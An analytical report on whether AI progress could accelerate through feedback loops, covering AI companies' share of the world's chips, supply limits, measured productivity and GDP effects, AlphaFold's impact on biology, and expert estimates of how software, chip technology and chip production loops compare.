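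Part of this growth comes from buying more chips and part from buying better ones. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that in the largest AI machines, the number of chips and the performance of each chip both rose 1.6-fold a year, so total performance grew about 2.6-fold a year. Spending on the hardware rose 1.9-fold a year, so higher spending accounts for most of the increase.

Growth in raw computing power understates how much more AI work the new chips can do. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while computing power grew 2.6-fold. By an informal estimate in Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), demand for tokens grew about tenfold a year, while the number that the world's chips could produce grew three- to fourfold.

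### The labs' share of the world's chips

The leading AI companies have been able to grow faster than chip production because they started with a small share of the world's chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20 to 30 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Together they had the equivalent of about 3.5 million Nvidia H100s, a widely used AI chip. OpenAI had about 1.7 million, Anthropic about 1.2 million and xAI about 0.6 million.

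Chipmakers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million by then, but buyers hadn't switched them all on. If installation takes three months, about 16 million were running and the three companies used 22 percent of them. If it takes six months, 12 million were running and they used 30 percent. The rest of the running chips did other jobs, such as choosing posts and advertisements for Meta's users, running smaller companies' models and serving Google's cloud customers.

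OpenAI's computing power quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025. If the three companies together start with 25 percent and keep growing fourfold a year, while the world's stock grows 2.5-fold, their share after t years is

0.25 × (4/2.5)^t

It reaches 100 percent when t = ln 4/ln 1.6, or about 2.9 years. The result depends heavily on how fast the world's stock grows, as the table shows.

| End of year | Share if world stock grows 2.5-fold a year | Share if it grows threefold a year |
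|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 25 percent | 25 percent |
| 2026 | 40 percent | 33 percent |
| 2027 | 64 percent | 44 percent |
| 2028 | over 100 percent | 59 percent |
| 2030 | – | over 100 percent |

The companies' growth would slow before they reached 100 percent, because Google and Meta won't give up all their chips. If the three could get at most 70 percent, fast growth would end in early 2028 in the first case. Their computing power would then double every nine months, in step with chip production, instead of every six.

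Anthropic's contracts point to a slowdown of this size. 22V Research (2026) finds that Anthropic's deals would increase its electrical power from 2 gigawatts at the start of 2026 to over 30 by the end of the decade, or roughly 1.7- to 2-fold a year. If its chips also became more efficient at OpenAI's recent pace, its computing power would grow about 2.3- to 2.6-fold a year, though Anthropic may sign more deals.

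According to Epoch AI, once the labs have used up the available chips, they could keep growing fourfold only if the whole industry's capital expenditure more than doubled every year. Even doubling would bring it from $1 trillion in 2027 to $8 trillion in 2030, around 7 or 8 percent of today's world output. Only an economy already growing much faster because of AI could afford this. The $8 trillion would still be far below the $25 trillion that GATE's imaginary planner would have spent in 2025.

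In the forecasts that Vanguard collected, financial analysts expect spending to stay between $1.1 and $1.2 trillion a year from 2027 to 2030. If chips become 30 percent more cost-effective each year, the new computing power bought with this flat spending would grow only 1.3-fold a year. The forecasts deserve some scepticism, since analysts raised their estimate for 2026 from $485 billion in January to about $730 billion in July. But they do show that investors aren't counting on a feedback loop that keeps accelerating.

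### Physical delays and limits

Money spent on computing power takes time to become working machines. Anthropic usually books its capacity 12 to 18 months in advance. Chips start operating a few weeks to six months after they are sold, and data centres take longer. In July 2026 the developer TeraWulf disclosed a lease for about 400 megawatts of data centre capacity in Kentucky, which it will deliver in stages across 2027 and 2028. Large power transformers alone take more than a year to make, according to Scenarica's *The Crossover* (2026).

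The shortage of electricity is mainly a shortage of sites with a large grid connection, permits and someone who can manage the construction. Fluidstack and Anthropic used five sites with several developers partly so that work could go ahead on all of them at once. OpenAI's data centres grew from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 gigawatts two years later, so the shortage hasn't prevented very fast growth, at least from a low base.

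Memory is a tighter limit. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data. Its share of the cost of an AI chip's components rose from 52 percent in early 2024 to 63 percent by 2026. Three companies supply nearly all the world's memory chips, and the investment bank Jefferies thinks the shortage has given them unprecedented power over prices, according to New Kerala's *AI Capex Boom Strains Hyperscalers' Cash Flow, DRAM Makers Gain Power* (2026). Epoch AI's *Data Insights* names memory and advanced packaging, the step that joins processor and memory, as the bottlenecks on AI chip production in 2025, when factories could have made more processors.

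New chip factories are the slowest part to add. GATE's timescale is based on construction times of 1.6 to 2.2 years, and the owner then has to install the machines and get them working. The most advanced factories also need lithography machines that only ASML makes, so if many companies built factories at once, they would soon have to wait for those machines.

Supply, rather than money, seems to be the main limit for the industry as a whole in late 2026. The price of renting chips rose about 30 percent in the first months of the year, whereas if money were the limit, chips would stand idle and rental prices would fall. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported in April that nearly $700 billion of capital expenditure was not enough to meet demand. In the third quarter, Anthropic couldn't meet its customers' demand with the capacity it had booked, so it bought $5 billion of short-term computing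 at well above the prices it usually pays. OpenAI is the likely exception, because its next orders depend on investors who have become harder to persuade.

If money were unlimited, the supply of memory, packaging and sites with power would limit growth in computing power for the first year or two. Suppliers can expand some of these quickly. The total computing power of the TPUs Broadcom shipped doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, because it shipped 65 percent more chips and shifted to more powerful ones. After the first year or two, advanced chip factories and lithography machines would probably become the limit.

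### From computing power to better models

Only part of the new computing power goes into making models better. In 2025, OpenAI used about half of its computing for research and training and half to serve users. Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on computing for research and training and $2.7 billion on computing to serve users. When chips are scarce, these uses compete, because a chip serving customers earns money now but doesn't help train the next model.

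Cunningham and colleagues use a figure of 15 percent more effective compute for each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index. At that rate, quadrupling computing power adds roughly 10 points, slightly more than the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. If computing power grew 2.5-fold a year instead of fourfold, it would add between 6 and 7 points a year. Running out of other companies' chips would therefore slow the progress that comes from more computing power by about a third, while software would continue to add its own gains.

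But computing power doesn't guarantee a good model. At the end of 2025 xAI had about half as many chips as Anthropic but less than a ninth of its revenue. In 2026 xAI rented its whole Colossus 1 data centre, equivalent to about 300,000 H100s, to Anthropic. The deal also includes part of a second site and is worth up to $15 billion a year. Chips are moving to the companies whose models earn the most from them, which strengthens the feedback loop inside those companies but doesn't increase the world's supply of chips.

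Starting with revenue and without borrowing, one pass through the loop would take around two years, including 12 to 18 months to get the machines and several more to train a model on them. Most of the computing power that Anthropic's 2026 revenue pays for will therefore reach its models in 2027 and 2028. Nobody can measure how much revenue the extra computing power adds until those models are on sale.

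## Measured effects of AI on output and on research outside AI

AI companies' sales show how much customers will pay for AI, but the general growth loop works only if those customers also produce more as a result. The general research loop works only if AI leads to discoveries that make ordinary industry more productive. AI clearly speeds up many individual tasks, but the data available in late 2026 don't show either loop speeding up AI development, and the effects researchers can measure are far too small to do so.

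### Workers and firms

Experiments consistently find that AI tools make people more productive at particular tasks, as Soto, Thieu and Allen note in *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (2026), a review of indicators for the Federal Reserve. A Goldman Sachs analysis of company earnings, described in Fortune (2026), found a median reported productivity gain of around 30 percent for two specific uses of AI. That figure may be too high, because companies that gained nothing have little reason to tell investors. The same analysis found no meaningful relationship between AI adoption and productivity across the economy.

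Both findings can be true, because the effect on the economy depends on how much work AI touches. A common approximation is

gain in output ≈ share of all work affected × average gain on that work

Mint's *The AI productivity boom is not here (yet)* (2026) cites an estimate that 41 percent of American workers used generative AI at work. If they used it for a tenth of their hours and got 30 percent more done in those hours, output would rise by 0.41 × 0.1 × 0.3, or about 1.2 percent. Spread over three years, that is 0.4 percentage points a year, which is easy to miss in national statistics.

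The tenth is a guess, and forecasts are very sensitive to such guesses. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares two 2024 papers, one by Daron Acemoglu and one by Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel. Both use the same formula but reach very different conclusions because their inputs differ.

Even the 1.2 percent figure rests on the assumption that time saved on a task becomes extra output. Soto and colleagues point out that this may not happen if the delay is elsewhere in the production process. For example, a programmer who writes code faster may still wait just as long for a colleague to review it.

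Studies of whole firms avoid this problem, but they have to account for the possibility that better-run firms may adopt AI sooner. Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues (2026) used data on more than 12,000 firms in the European Union and the US. They assigned European firms the adoption rates of comparable American firms, so that a European firm's own quality would not bias the result. They estimated that adopting AI raises output per worker by 4 percent, with no loss of jobs.

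The 4 percent estimate is probably the most useful single number for the general growth loop, though it has weaknesses. American firms may adopt AI fastest in industries that are doing well everywhere for other reasons. Aldasoro and colleagues attribute the gain to capital deepening (more equipment and software per worker). Firms had to pay for that capital, so the gain after costs is less than 4 percent. If firms that produce half of a country's output adopted AI and gained the full 4 percent, national output per worker would be 2 percent higher.

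*Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) finds that AI adoption is growing rapidly but that most American firms use AI lightly or not at all. Soto and colleagues cite surveys with similar findings, including one of nearly 750 executives in *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026).

### National productivity statistics

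Output per hour in American business outside farming rose at an annual rate of 3.6 percent in the third quarter of 2026, according to The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). Over the whole year it rose 2.1 percent, close to the average of 2.2 percent a year since late 2019, a period that includes three years before ChatGPT existed.

Recent productivity growth has been faster than the 1.5 percent a year recorded between 2007 and 2019. CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* reports a larger increase, from about 1.3 percent a year in 2013–2019 to 2.4 percent since 2022. CSIS thinks the pattern across industries doesn't fit well with technology optimists' view that the jump is an early benefit of new technology. Carollo and colleagues also conclude that the pickup probably has causes that predate generative AI.

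Mint suggests that stricter immigration policy raised average output per worker by reducing the number of workers in farming and construction, where output per worker is low. This raises the average even if nobody works any better. Mint suggests that a sharp fall in temporary employment had a similar effect. Research at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco found that underlying productivity gains were close to zero after removing the effect of the investment boom.

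A better test is whether productivity has grown faster where people use AI more. Soto and colleagues sort industries by exposure to AI, with information, finance and professional services at the top and construction, transport and hospitality near the bottom. Productivity has grown faster in the most exposed industries, but the trends in all the groups have been fairly consistent over time. If AI were causing the difference, the gap should have widened after 2022.

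Some economists think AI's effect on productivity is already visible in economic data. In *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, Alex Imas first wrote that the gains seen in experiments had not reached the national figures, but he changed his mind in March 2026 after a large upward revision to the data. In *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA’s Industry Economic Accounts*, Highfill and Samuels (2026) also find in their baseline model that AI makes industries more productive. They estimated this indirectly because the national accounts have no separate entry for AI.

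Revisions to the national data are weak evidence either way. In November the Bureau of Labor Statistics raised its figure for the second quarter from 1.4 to 2.1 percent. That correction is as large as the difference between the 2007–2019 average and the average since. Given the results for workers and firms, a small AI effect seems likely, perhaps a few tenths of a point a year, but the national data can't confirm it.

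### Why data centres raise GDP

Gross domestic product (GDP) includes spending on new buildings and equipment, so building a data centre adds the same amount to that year's GDP whether or not anyone ever uses its chips. Growth caused by construction is therefore evidence about the investment loop, but it does not show whether AI has made anyone more productive.

Spending on AI data centres raises GDP by less than the amount spent when equipment is imported, because GDP counts only what a country produces itself. Computing equipment makes up about three-quarters of the cost of an AI data centre, according to The Spokesman-Review's *This economic idea transfixed Wall Street and Washington* (2026). If a company spends $100 million on a data centre and imports all of that equipment, American GDP rises by only $25 million.

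This explains most of the disagreement about how far AI spending has driven growth. The estimates below are for the US.

| Estimate | Period | Imports subtracted? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jason Furman, cited by Mint | first half of 2025 | no | about 90 percent of growth |
| Goldman Sachs, cited by The Spokesman-Review | 2025 | yes | "basically zero" |
| Soto and colleagues | first quarter of 2026 | yes | 0.73 points of 2.1 percent growth |
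| James Knightley of the bank ING | year to second quarter of 2026 | no | 44 to 50 percent of growth |

Imports of computers and parts alone reduced GDP growth by 0.45 percentage points in the first quarter of 2026, according to Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026). The 0.73 points left after subtracting these imports may overstate AI's contribution, because the calculation includes ordinary software and office computers. Global News' *AI is not adding to Canada's GDP* reports that Canadian businesses import 75 percent of such equipment, and that economists at the Royal Bank of Canada estimate AI's net effect on the country's GDP at about zero.

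Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, has since made a more complete estimate using the Federal Reserve's model of the economy. In this simulation, the data centre boom has raised American GDP by about 0.3 percent in total. Adding the rise in share prices, which makes households richer and more willing to spend, brings the effect to about 0.6 percent. In the model, the extra demand also pushes up interest rates and discourages other investment, such as housing, because the economy was already near full employment. Simpler accounts leave this out. If the boom ended and the share gains disappeared, the effects would roughly reverse.

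Furman thinks AI has also begun to raise productivity, but he says the signs are debatable and not large, and he leaves any such gain out of the 0.6 percent.

Imports are subtracted in calculating GDP, but this hardly matters for AI progress, because a chip made in Taiwan runs the same models as one made in Arizona. The investment loop is much easier to see in company accounts and chip sales than in GDP.

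### How large the effect on output would have to be

American output is about $31 trillion a year, and the largest technology companies' capital expenditure in 2026 is $777 billion, or about 2.5 percent of that. If AI made the whole economy 1 percent more productive and investors kept spending the same share of output on AI, their spending would rise by about $8 billion, compared with the actual rise of $361 billion in 2026.

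An extra 1 percent of output is $310 billion. Investors could put a larger share of it into AI, but even all of it would pay for less than one year's increase in spending on data centres and chips. Nearly all the money has instead come from customers moving their spending to AI and investors betting on future sales.

AI's effects on output also appear too small to meet the condition for accelerating progress. On the rough figures that Cunningham and colleagues use, each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index would have to raise output by about 4 percent. If AI caused all of the 0.6 percentage points by which productivity growth in the latest year exceeded the 2007–2019 average, it would have raised output by about 1 percent since early 2025. The best Claude model gained 16 points on the index over that period, so the gain would be 0.06 percent per point, less than one-sixtieth of what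 the condition requires.

This comparison doesn't capture the full effect that existing models could have, because firms are still learning to use them. Joël Blit, an economist at the University of Waterloo, told Global News that firms first use a new technology as a direct replacement in their existing routines, which improves productivity only slightly. The large gains come when someone redesigns the business, as Amazon did with bookselling while Barnes & Noble used the internet to keep better track of its stock. The response of output to AI could therefore grow a good deal without any new models, though it would have to grow enormously to close a gap of this size.

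AI could raise productivity growth enough to show up in the statistics while adding little to the growth of AI spending. If national productivity growth stayed one percentage point above its recent 2.2 percent for about three years, and productivity grew faster in the industries most exposed to AI than in the rest, AI would be the natural explanation. Living standards would benefit greatly, but this would add only about one percentage point to the annual growth of AI spending, which was 87 percent in 2026. For higher output to account for even a tenth of that growth, AI would have to add nearly 9 percentage points to annual output growth.

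The general growth loop would matter more if the investment boom slowed. Once AI companies can no longer take a larger share of the economy, their spending can grow only as fast as the economy does, so each extra percentage point of economic growth allows their spending to grow by one more point.

### AlphaFold and the rest of biology

Measuring AI's effect on research is harder, because science has no equivalent of output per hour. The clearest evidence comes from AlphaFold2, a Google DeepMind system that predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein from its genetic sequence. Working out one shape by experiment takes months or years and can cost $100,000 or more. Google DeepMind published 365,000 predicted shapes in July 2021 and more than 200 million a year later.

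In *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, Hill and Stein (2026) first examined 61,638 protein structures that researchers had determined by experiment and deposited in a public database between 2017 and early 2024. The number of new structures stayed about the same after AlphaFold's release, which suggests that AlphaFold did not replace this work. Researchers weren't just finishing old projects, since over 60 percent of the structures deposited near the end of the period used experimental data collected after the release.

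Researchers did change how they worked. The most common experimental method for finding a protein's shape is to fire X-rays at a crystal of the protein and calculate the shape from the pattern they make. The calculation is quicker and easier if researchers can start from the known shape of a similar protein. For proteins without any known relative, the share of X-ray projects using this shortcut rose by 21 percentage points, from just under half. By the end of the period, AlphaFold predictions were the starting point for more than half of the projects that used the shortcut on proteins without a close relative, and for about 10 percent of those that used it on other proteins.

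Hill and Stein then looked for downstream effects in a database of about 570,000 important proteins. Fewer than 7 percent had an experimental structure before AlphaFold. A prediction added little for proteins that already had one, but it provided a previously unknown structure for the others. Comparing the two groups from 2017 to 2024, they found that basic research increased on the proteins without earlier structures relative to those with them. They found no such increase in early drug research, where scientists test which molecules bind to a protein.

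The drug result is noisy, and companies leave much of this testing unpublished. The basic research result measures a shift between two groups of proteins, so it would look the same whether scientists did more research in total or only moved from familiar proteins to new ones. A faster method could also have let structural biologists attempt harder proteins, which a count of structures wouldn't show.

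Still, this breakthrough solved a problem that had occupied biologists for half a century, came with free data and won a Nobel Prize. Three years after the breakthrough, it had not visibly changed the next stage of applied research. This suggests that an AI discovery may spread slowly through a field in which people still have to do the experiments.

Protein research is also only distantly related to AI hardware. Materials and energy research are much more closely related, and economists could study them with the same design. They could compare how many materials reached a pilot plant in two groups: those whose properties were unknown until AI predicted them, and those that chemists had already measured. AI would probably face similar bottlenecks in these fields, since a laboratory has to make a promising compound before a factory can try it.

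### Papers that acknowledge AI

More scientists say they use language models. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that 17 percent of biology preprints (papers posted before formal publication) acknowledge using them. That is nearly as many as acknowledge specialized tools such as AlphaFold. In mathematics, the share acknowledging AI of any kind rose from 4 percent in April to 25 percent in August.

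These figures measure adoption, not productivity. A biologist who uses a chatbot to correct the English in a finished paper may acknowledge it in the same way as one who uses it to plan an experiment. An acknowledgement also doesn't show what the scientist would have produced without the tool. The mathematics figures are a little more informative, because Epoch AI also found that only 6 percent of the papers credited AI with a substantial research contribution.

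More honest disclosure could explain part of the rise in acknowledged AI use. Times Higher Education's *Fear of stigma blamed* (2026) describes a study by researchers at Peking University of more than 75,000 papers published since 2023. Only 76 disclosed using AI writing tools, about one in 40 of the papers the researchers suspected of using them. With so much use undisclosed, the acknowledged share could multiply without any change in how scientists work.

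Paper counts don't show whether AI has improved research. *Does GenAI Rewrite How We Write?* (2025) uses a time-series analysis of more than two million preprints to look for a break in the trend after generative AI arrived. This can show that scientists are writing more, but other things changed in the same years, and AI makes papers easier to write even if the research is no better. A more convincing study would give AI tools to randomly chosen laboratories and later count how many of their results other groups had reproduced or used.

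### From theorems to hardware

The best evidence that AI can do original research comes from mathematics. Carollo and colleagues mention the "apparent resolution" of the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, as an example of AI speeding up research. The problem concerns whether the equations for flowing liquids and gases always have smooth solutions, which generations of mathematicians had failed to settle. Results like this make it hard to argue that AI can only recombine what people already know.

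Mathematics is an unusually favourable field, though, because a computer can check a proof and nobody has to build anything. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish between narrow capabilities, which help with easily checked work such as coding, optimizing algorithms and much of mathematics, and broad capabilities, which raise economic output. They think narrow capabilities could accelerate without broad ones. The AlphaFold results fit this distinction, since AI did its part of the work very well but laboratories continued at much the same pace.

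Most theorems have no direct use in designing chips or power stations. Engineers who design cooling systems for data centres already simulate the flow of air and water numerically, and a proof about the underlying equations doesn't make those simulations faster. New algorithms are more likely to help, because chip designers use optimization and logic-checking software every day. But an algorithm that is faster in theory may run faster in practice only on problems larger than anyone will ever need to solve.

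If an AI system found a practical improvement late in 2026, suppliers could add it to chip-design software within months. If it improved a chip whose design was finished in mid-2027, that chip would start running AI around mid-2028, assuming the same 13 months that OpenAI's Jalapeño took from finished design to first installation. This is a fast case, and it belongs to the chip technology loop because the benefit comes through better chips.

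### Lags and early signs in research

A new material takes longer. In Hill and Stein's data, the median time from collecting experimental data to depositing the result was 11 months, and another five passed before publication. A company with its own laboratory could skip some of this time. If a discovery then needed a new factory, construction would take about two years, and making and installing the first products perhaps another six months. The total is nearly four years, not counting the time needed to get a laboratory process running reliably at industrial scale, which may well be the longest step.

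Cheaper electricity would reduce the cost of AI data centres only slightly. A one-gigawatt data centre costs $38 billion, or $7.6 billion a year when spread over five years. Running it at full power all year takes about $600 million of electricity at 7 cents a kilowatt-hour, so a discovery that halved the price of electricity would cut the combined annual cost by about 4 percent. A discovery that let developers connect new power plants a year sooner would be worth far more, because a lack of sites with enough power is one of the shortages that hold back construction.

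If AI's help to research is spread across the whole economy, its effect will be very hard to detect. If AI made every researcher outside AI and chips 10 percent more productive, general productivity would eventually be about 3 percent higher, using the returns to research that Davidson and colleagues use. Over 20 years, that gain averages 0.15 percentage points a year, about a fifth of the Bureau of Labor Statistics' latest quarterly revision. Even full automation of this research would not be enough to make growth accelerate by itself.

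AI's effects should appear in total factor productivity, which measures output for a given amount of labour and capital. But Soto and colleagues warn that gains from AI are easy to credit to the wrong cause, and that past technologies of this importance raised measured productivity only years after the investment. Any effect on AI should appear sooner in narrower figures, such as the cost of high-bandwidth memory or the time needed to connect a data centre to the grid. Attributing an improvement in either to the general research loop would require tracing it to a particular discovery outside AI and chips, and showing that AI had helped to make it. So far, the costs that AI affects most visibly are rising, as demand from data centres pushes up the price of memory chips.

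## Expert judgements on which loop comes first and runs fastest

Economic data can't show how fast the indirect loops would run if AI did most of the work, because that has never happened. Researchers comparing the loops therefore have to combine a few measurements with a lot of judgement. Most who have published a comparison think progress would eventually accelerate. They disagree about whether AI will take over AI research before it takes over ordinary jobs, and about how much people and institutions will slow progress down.

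### Forethought's comparison

Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill made the most direct comparison of the loops in their 2025 paper for Forethought. For each loop, they estimated the time lag, the chance that it could sustain accelerating progress by itself, and how far it could raise effective compute before reaching physical limits. They measured this room for growth in orders of magnitude (factors of ten), so 12 orders of magnitude is a trillionfold increase.

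| Loop | Time lag | Chance of sustaining acceleration alone | Room for growth, in orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| direct loop | months | 50 percent | 12 |
| chip technology loop | many months | 65 percent | 6 |
| chip production loop | years | 80 percent | 5 |

These probabilities apply only once AI does all the work in a loop, and they leave out regulation, conflict and anything else people might do to slow progress. Davidson and his co-authors call the numbers very rough.

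A developer needs about three months to train a new leading model, and less time to fine-tune an existing one. Factories have to adopt better chip technology, and then need many months to make a large stock of new chips. Making more chips usually requires building new factories first.

Davidson and his co-authors expect AI to take over the work in the same order: AI research, then chip engineering, then chip production. AI companies can generate the training data they need from their own researchers' work, which they can access directly. They have less to train on for chip engineering because chip engineers mostly work for other companies, do a wider variety of tasks and pass on much of their knowledge from master to apprentice. Many of the engineers' ideas also have to be tested in physical experiments. Chip production comes last because it requires advanced robots.

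A company trying to speed up AI would have its own reasons to follow this order. It would start with the software changes that bring results soonest, and turn to chip design as those ran out. It would also try to shorten the longer lags, for example by finding faster ways to build factories.

### Why the slowest loop gets the highest chance

A long lag slows a loop, but whether the loop accelerates depends on its returns, r. The chances in the table reflect Forethought's confidence that r is above 1 for each loop. Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025) gives the reasoning and describes itself as a rough research note.

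For software, r could easily be on either side of 1. Estimates range from 0.8 for chess programs to 3.5 for problem-solving software, with 1.4 for image recognition. Davidson and Thomas Houlden's 2025 estimate, which also counts new abilities and allows for limited computing power, is 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. A chance of about 50 percent is a fair summary of these estimates.

The chip estimate starts with r at 5. This falls to 3 because only about 60 percent of the input to chip research is human thinking. Better chips also let developers train a more capable model, as well as run more copies of the old one, and Forethought guesses that this doubles r to 6. It then drops to about 4 because research gets harder, and a little further because chips are approaching physical limits.

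The doubling is the least secure of these steps. Without it, r would be about 2. It would fall further, to about 1, if half of the historical improvement in chips came from advances in other industries. A 65 percent chance therefore seems reasonable, even though the headline value is far above the threshold.

The case for chip production hardly depends on research data. If robots can do all the work, doubling the number of robots doubles output, so r is already 1, and better robots raise it further. Scarce raw materials could lower it, but Forethought argues that innovation has more than made up for scarcity in the past.

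The note also uses human population growth as an example. A larger population could farm more land and think of better ways to farm it. The population took about 140 years to double from 800 million, 60 years to double again and 40 years to double after that. Growth has since slowed, largely because people have chosen to have fewer children, which is the kind of human decision that the 80 percent figure leaves out.

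A loop that is likely to accelerate may still accelerate only slightly. In the simple growth model with one technology and a λ of 1, suppose the first doubling takes two years. If r is 1.1, ten doublings take about 15 years, compared with 20 years at a constant rate. If r is 4, they take about five years, provided the time lags allow it. Chip production is the loop most likely to accelerate, but chip technology would accelerate much faster if the estimate of its returns is even roughly right.

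### Combining the loops

Forethought gives a 75 percent chance that the software and chip technology loops together would sustain acceleration, and a 90 percent chance that all three loops together would. Both figures would be higher if the loops were independent. The chance that at least one loop was strong enough on its own would then be 82.5 percent for the first two and 96.5 percent for all three, even before counting cases where two weak loops are strong enough together.

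The lower figures make sense because the loops could fail for shared reasons. More computing power might not produce much more intelligence, which would weaken both chip loops. More intelligence might not help much with research, which would weaken all three. These shared risks make the extreme outcomes, very fast acceleration and none at all, more likely than they would be if the loops were independent.

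The combined chances also give a rough measure of how much the indirect loops matter. The direct loop is enough by itself in 50 percent of cases. Acceleration also requires better chip technology in another 25 percent and more chip production in 15 percent, while progress doesn't accelerate in the remaining 10 percent. So even researchers who expect software to come first think there is about a 40 percent chance that acceleration would depend on hardware.

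### Room for growth and three scenarios

The software limit of 12 orders of magnitude is the most speculative. Forethought assumes that the first AI as capable as the best people will need about 10²⁹ operations to train. A human brain uses roughly 10²⁴ while growing up, so matching its efficiency would save five orders of magnitude. The other seven are a guess about how far software could exceed the brain's efficiency.

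The figure for chips has a firmer basis in physics. Present chip technology could improve by about two orders of magnitude. An improvement of six in total would bring it close to Landauer's limit, the least energy that ordinary computing needs to erase a bit of information. The GATE simulation allows an improvement of five. The number of chips could grow by about five orders of magnitude using energy captured on Earth, and by nine more using all the sun's energy, captured from space.

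Hardware therefore accounts for 11 of the 23 orders of magnitude available on Earth, and software for the other 12. If the recent link between effective compute and capability holds, software would add about four jumps as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, chip technology another two, and chip production about two more. The jumps from chip production would be slow at first. At one doubling a year, which is close to the estimates for automated industry, production would take about 17 years to grow by five orders of magnitude.

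Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill describe three scenarios that they find fairly plausible:

- In the gradual scenario, software and chip technology are too weak to accelerate progress even together. Acceleration has to wait for automated chip production, and starts at about the pace of 2020 to 2024. It eventually becomes extremely fast, with effective compute doubling within months or less.
- The bumpy scenario starts with a burst of software progress that slows down after about a thousandfold gain. The chip loops take over later, slowly at first.
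- In the rapid scenario, software improves at least a millionfold within months. The resulting AI finds ways to make chips and build factories much faster, so the chip loops are already moving quickly when software progress begins to level off.

Combining the estimates gives the conditions for the gradual scenario a probability of only about 15 percent. But the estimates don't account for regulation and conflict, which would probably make slow paths more likely. Forethought points out that strategists have paid relatively little attention to the first two scenarios, in which AI far beyond human ability arrives only after long delays and extensive industrial construction.

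The order of the loops also affects who could slow them down. A burst of software progress could happen inside a single American company that already owns enough chips. Progress in chip technology would require cooperation from suppliers in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands. Growth in chip production would favour countries that can build industry quickly, such as China and the Gulf states. More governments could block a loop that runs through more countries, which is another reason to be careful with an 80 percent estimate that leaves out politics.

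### The case that broad automation comes first

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett reject this order in a 2025 essay for Epoch AI. They expect AI to take over a large share of ordinary jobs before it can fully replace researchers, and they think most of the resulting growth will come from those jobs. They call this a "general automation explosion".

Erdil and Barnett start from American growth between 1988 and 2022, when output per hour rose about 1.9 percent a year. Research by private companies contributed about 0.2 percentage points of that, and Erdil and Barnett estimate that public research contributed roughly as much, which brings research to about a fifth of the total. Additional equipment and buildings account for around half, and much of the rest comes from better management, learning on the job and the spread of existing knowledge.

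They also compare the effects of extra labour and extra research. In the US economy, 1 percent more labour raises output by about 0.6 percent, which they think is probably five times the effect of 1 percent more research. Even if research caused all the growth in general productivity, as Bloom and colleagues assume, 1 percent more research would raise output by about 0.3 percent, half as much as the same increase in labour.

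Davidson and colleagues' growth condition also gives research outside AI and chips about half the weight of ordinary production. The two sides therefore largely agree that the general research loop is weak, but they disagree about research on AI and chips. An average over all American research provides little evidence about those two fields.

Erdil and Barnett's numbers can also be read as favouring research. They note that the US spends about 20 times as much on labour in general as on research labour. If research has a fifth of the effect for a twentieth of the wages, each dollar spent on research labour does up to four times as much for growth as a dollar spent on labour in general. This matters while AI workers are scarce and companies have to choose where to use them. Erdil and Barnett have a good answer, which is that most of the benefit of research goes to people other than the company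 that pays for it. A company selling AI will therefore often earn more from ordinary office work.

Their other main argument is that research often takes more than abstract reasoning. They had GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model, sort the tasks in 12 research occupations by whether they needed only abstract reasoning, skilled use of a computer, or physical presence, and many fell into the last two groups. By the time AI can run a laboratory, coordinate with colleagues and finish a project lasting months, they argue, it'll be able to do most other jobs too.

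For AI research in particular, they rely on the argument that experiments need scarce computing power. They accept that if thinking were the only input, software progress would be about as likely as not to accelerate by itself, which is also Forethought's figure.

Events since the essay came out favour Forethought's order so far. AI now writes most of the code at some leading AI companies, while its effect on national productivity is too small to measure reliably. But Erdil and Barnett's prediction is about complete automation of research, which hasn't happened, so it could still be right.

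### Objections and a reply

In an online discussion of the essay, one reader objected that AI research is unusually easy to automate early. The reader argued that its workers are expensive to employ, few regulations protect their jobs, and the companies building AI know the work well and own records of it. Mistakes also matter less in research than in surgery, because a few excellent ideas can make up for many bad ones. The same reader pointed out that the essay never discusses AI improving chip technology. This seems the most serious omission, since chip research is the largest term in the growth condition.

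Another reader thought the historical figures underestimate what automated research could do. Scientists take decades to train, can do only a few hours of hard thinking a day and can keep only a few things in mind at once. These limits partly explain why past research was slow, and AI wouldn't share them. A third objected that coding tools had only recently become good, so the fact that research hadn't yet exploded was weak evidence of a bottleneck.

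One of the essay's two authors replied that he expects AI to match or surpass people at virtually everything in the long run, but that this doesn't contradict the essay. He argued that technological progress depends on much more than formal research, including infrastructure, tools and the workers who put inventions into use. He restated the claim to say that automating research alone would raise output by much less than automating labour in general.

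That version of the claim is easier to defend, but it does little to settle the original dispute. Even if broad automation adds far more to national output, automating AI research, a tiny part of the economy, could do far more to speed up AI.

### Human and organizational limits

A third group of researchers puts less weight on either kind of automation. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but think that the speed of human and organizational change will limit the pace. In medicine, for example, AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years because of regulations and safety risks. They ask whether better computer simulations or different regulatory institutions could make testing faster.

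This fits the lack of any visible response to AlphaFold in early drug research. If Kapoor and his co-authors are right, the general growth and general research loops will stay slow even if AI becomes far more capable.

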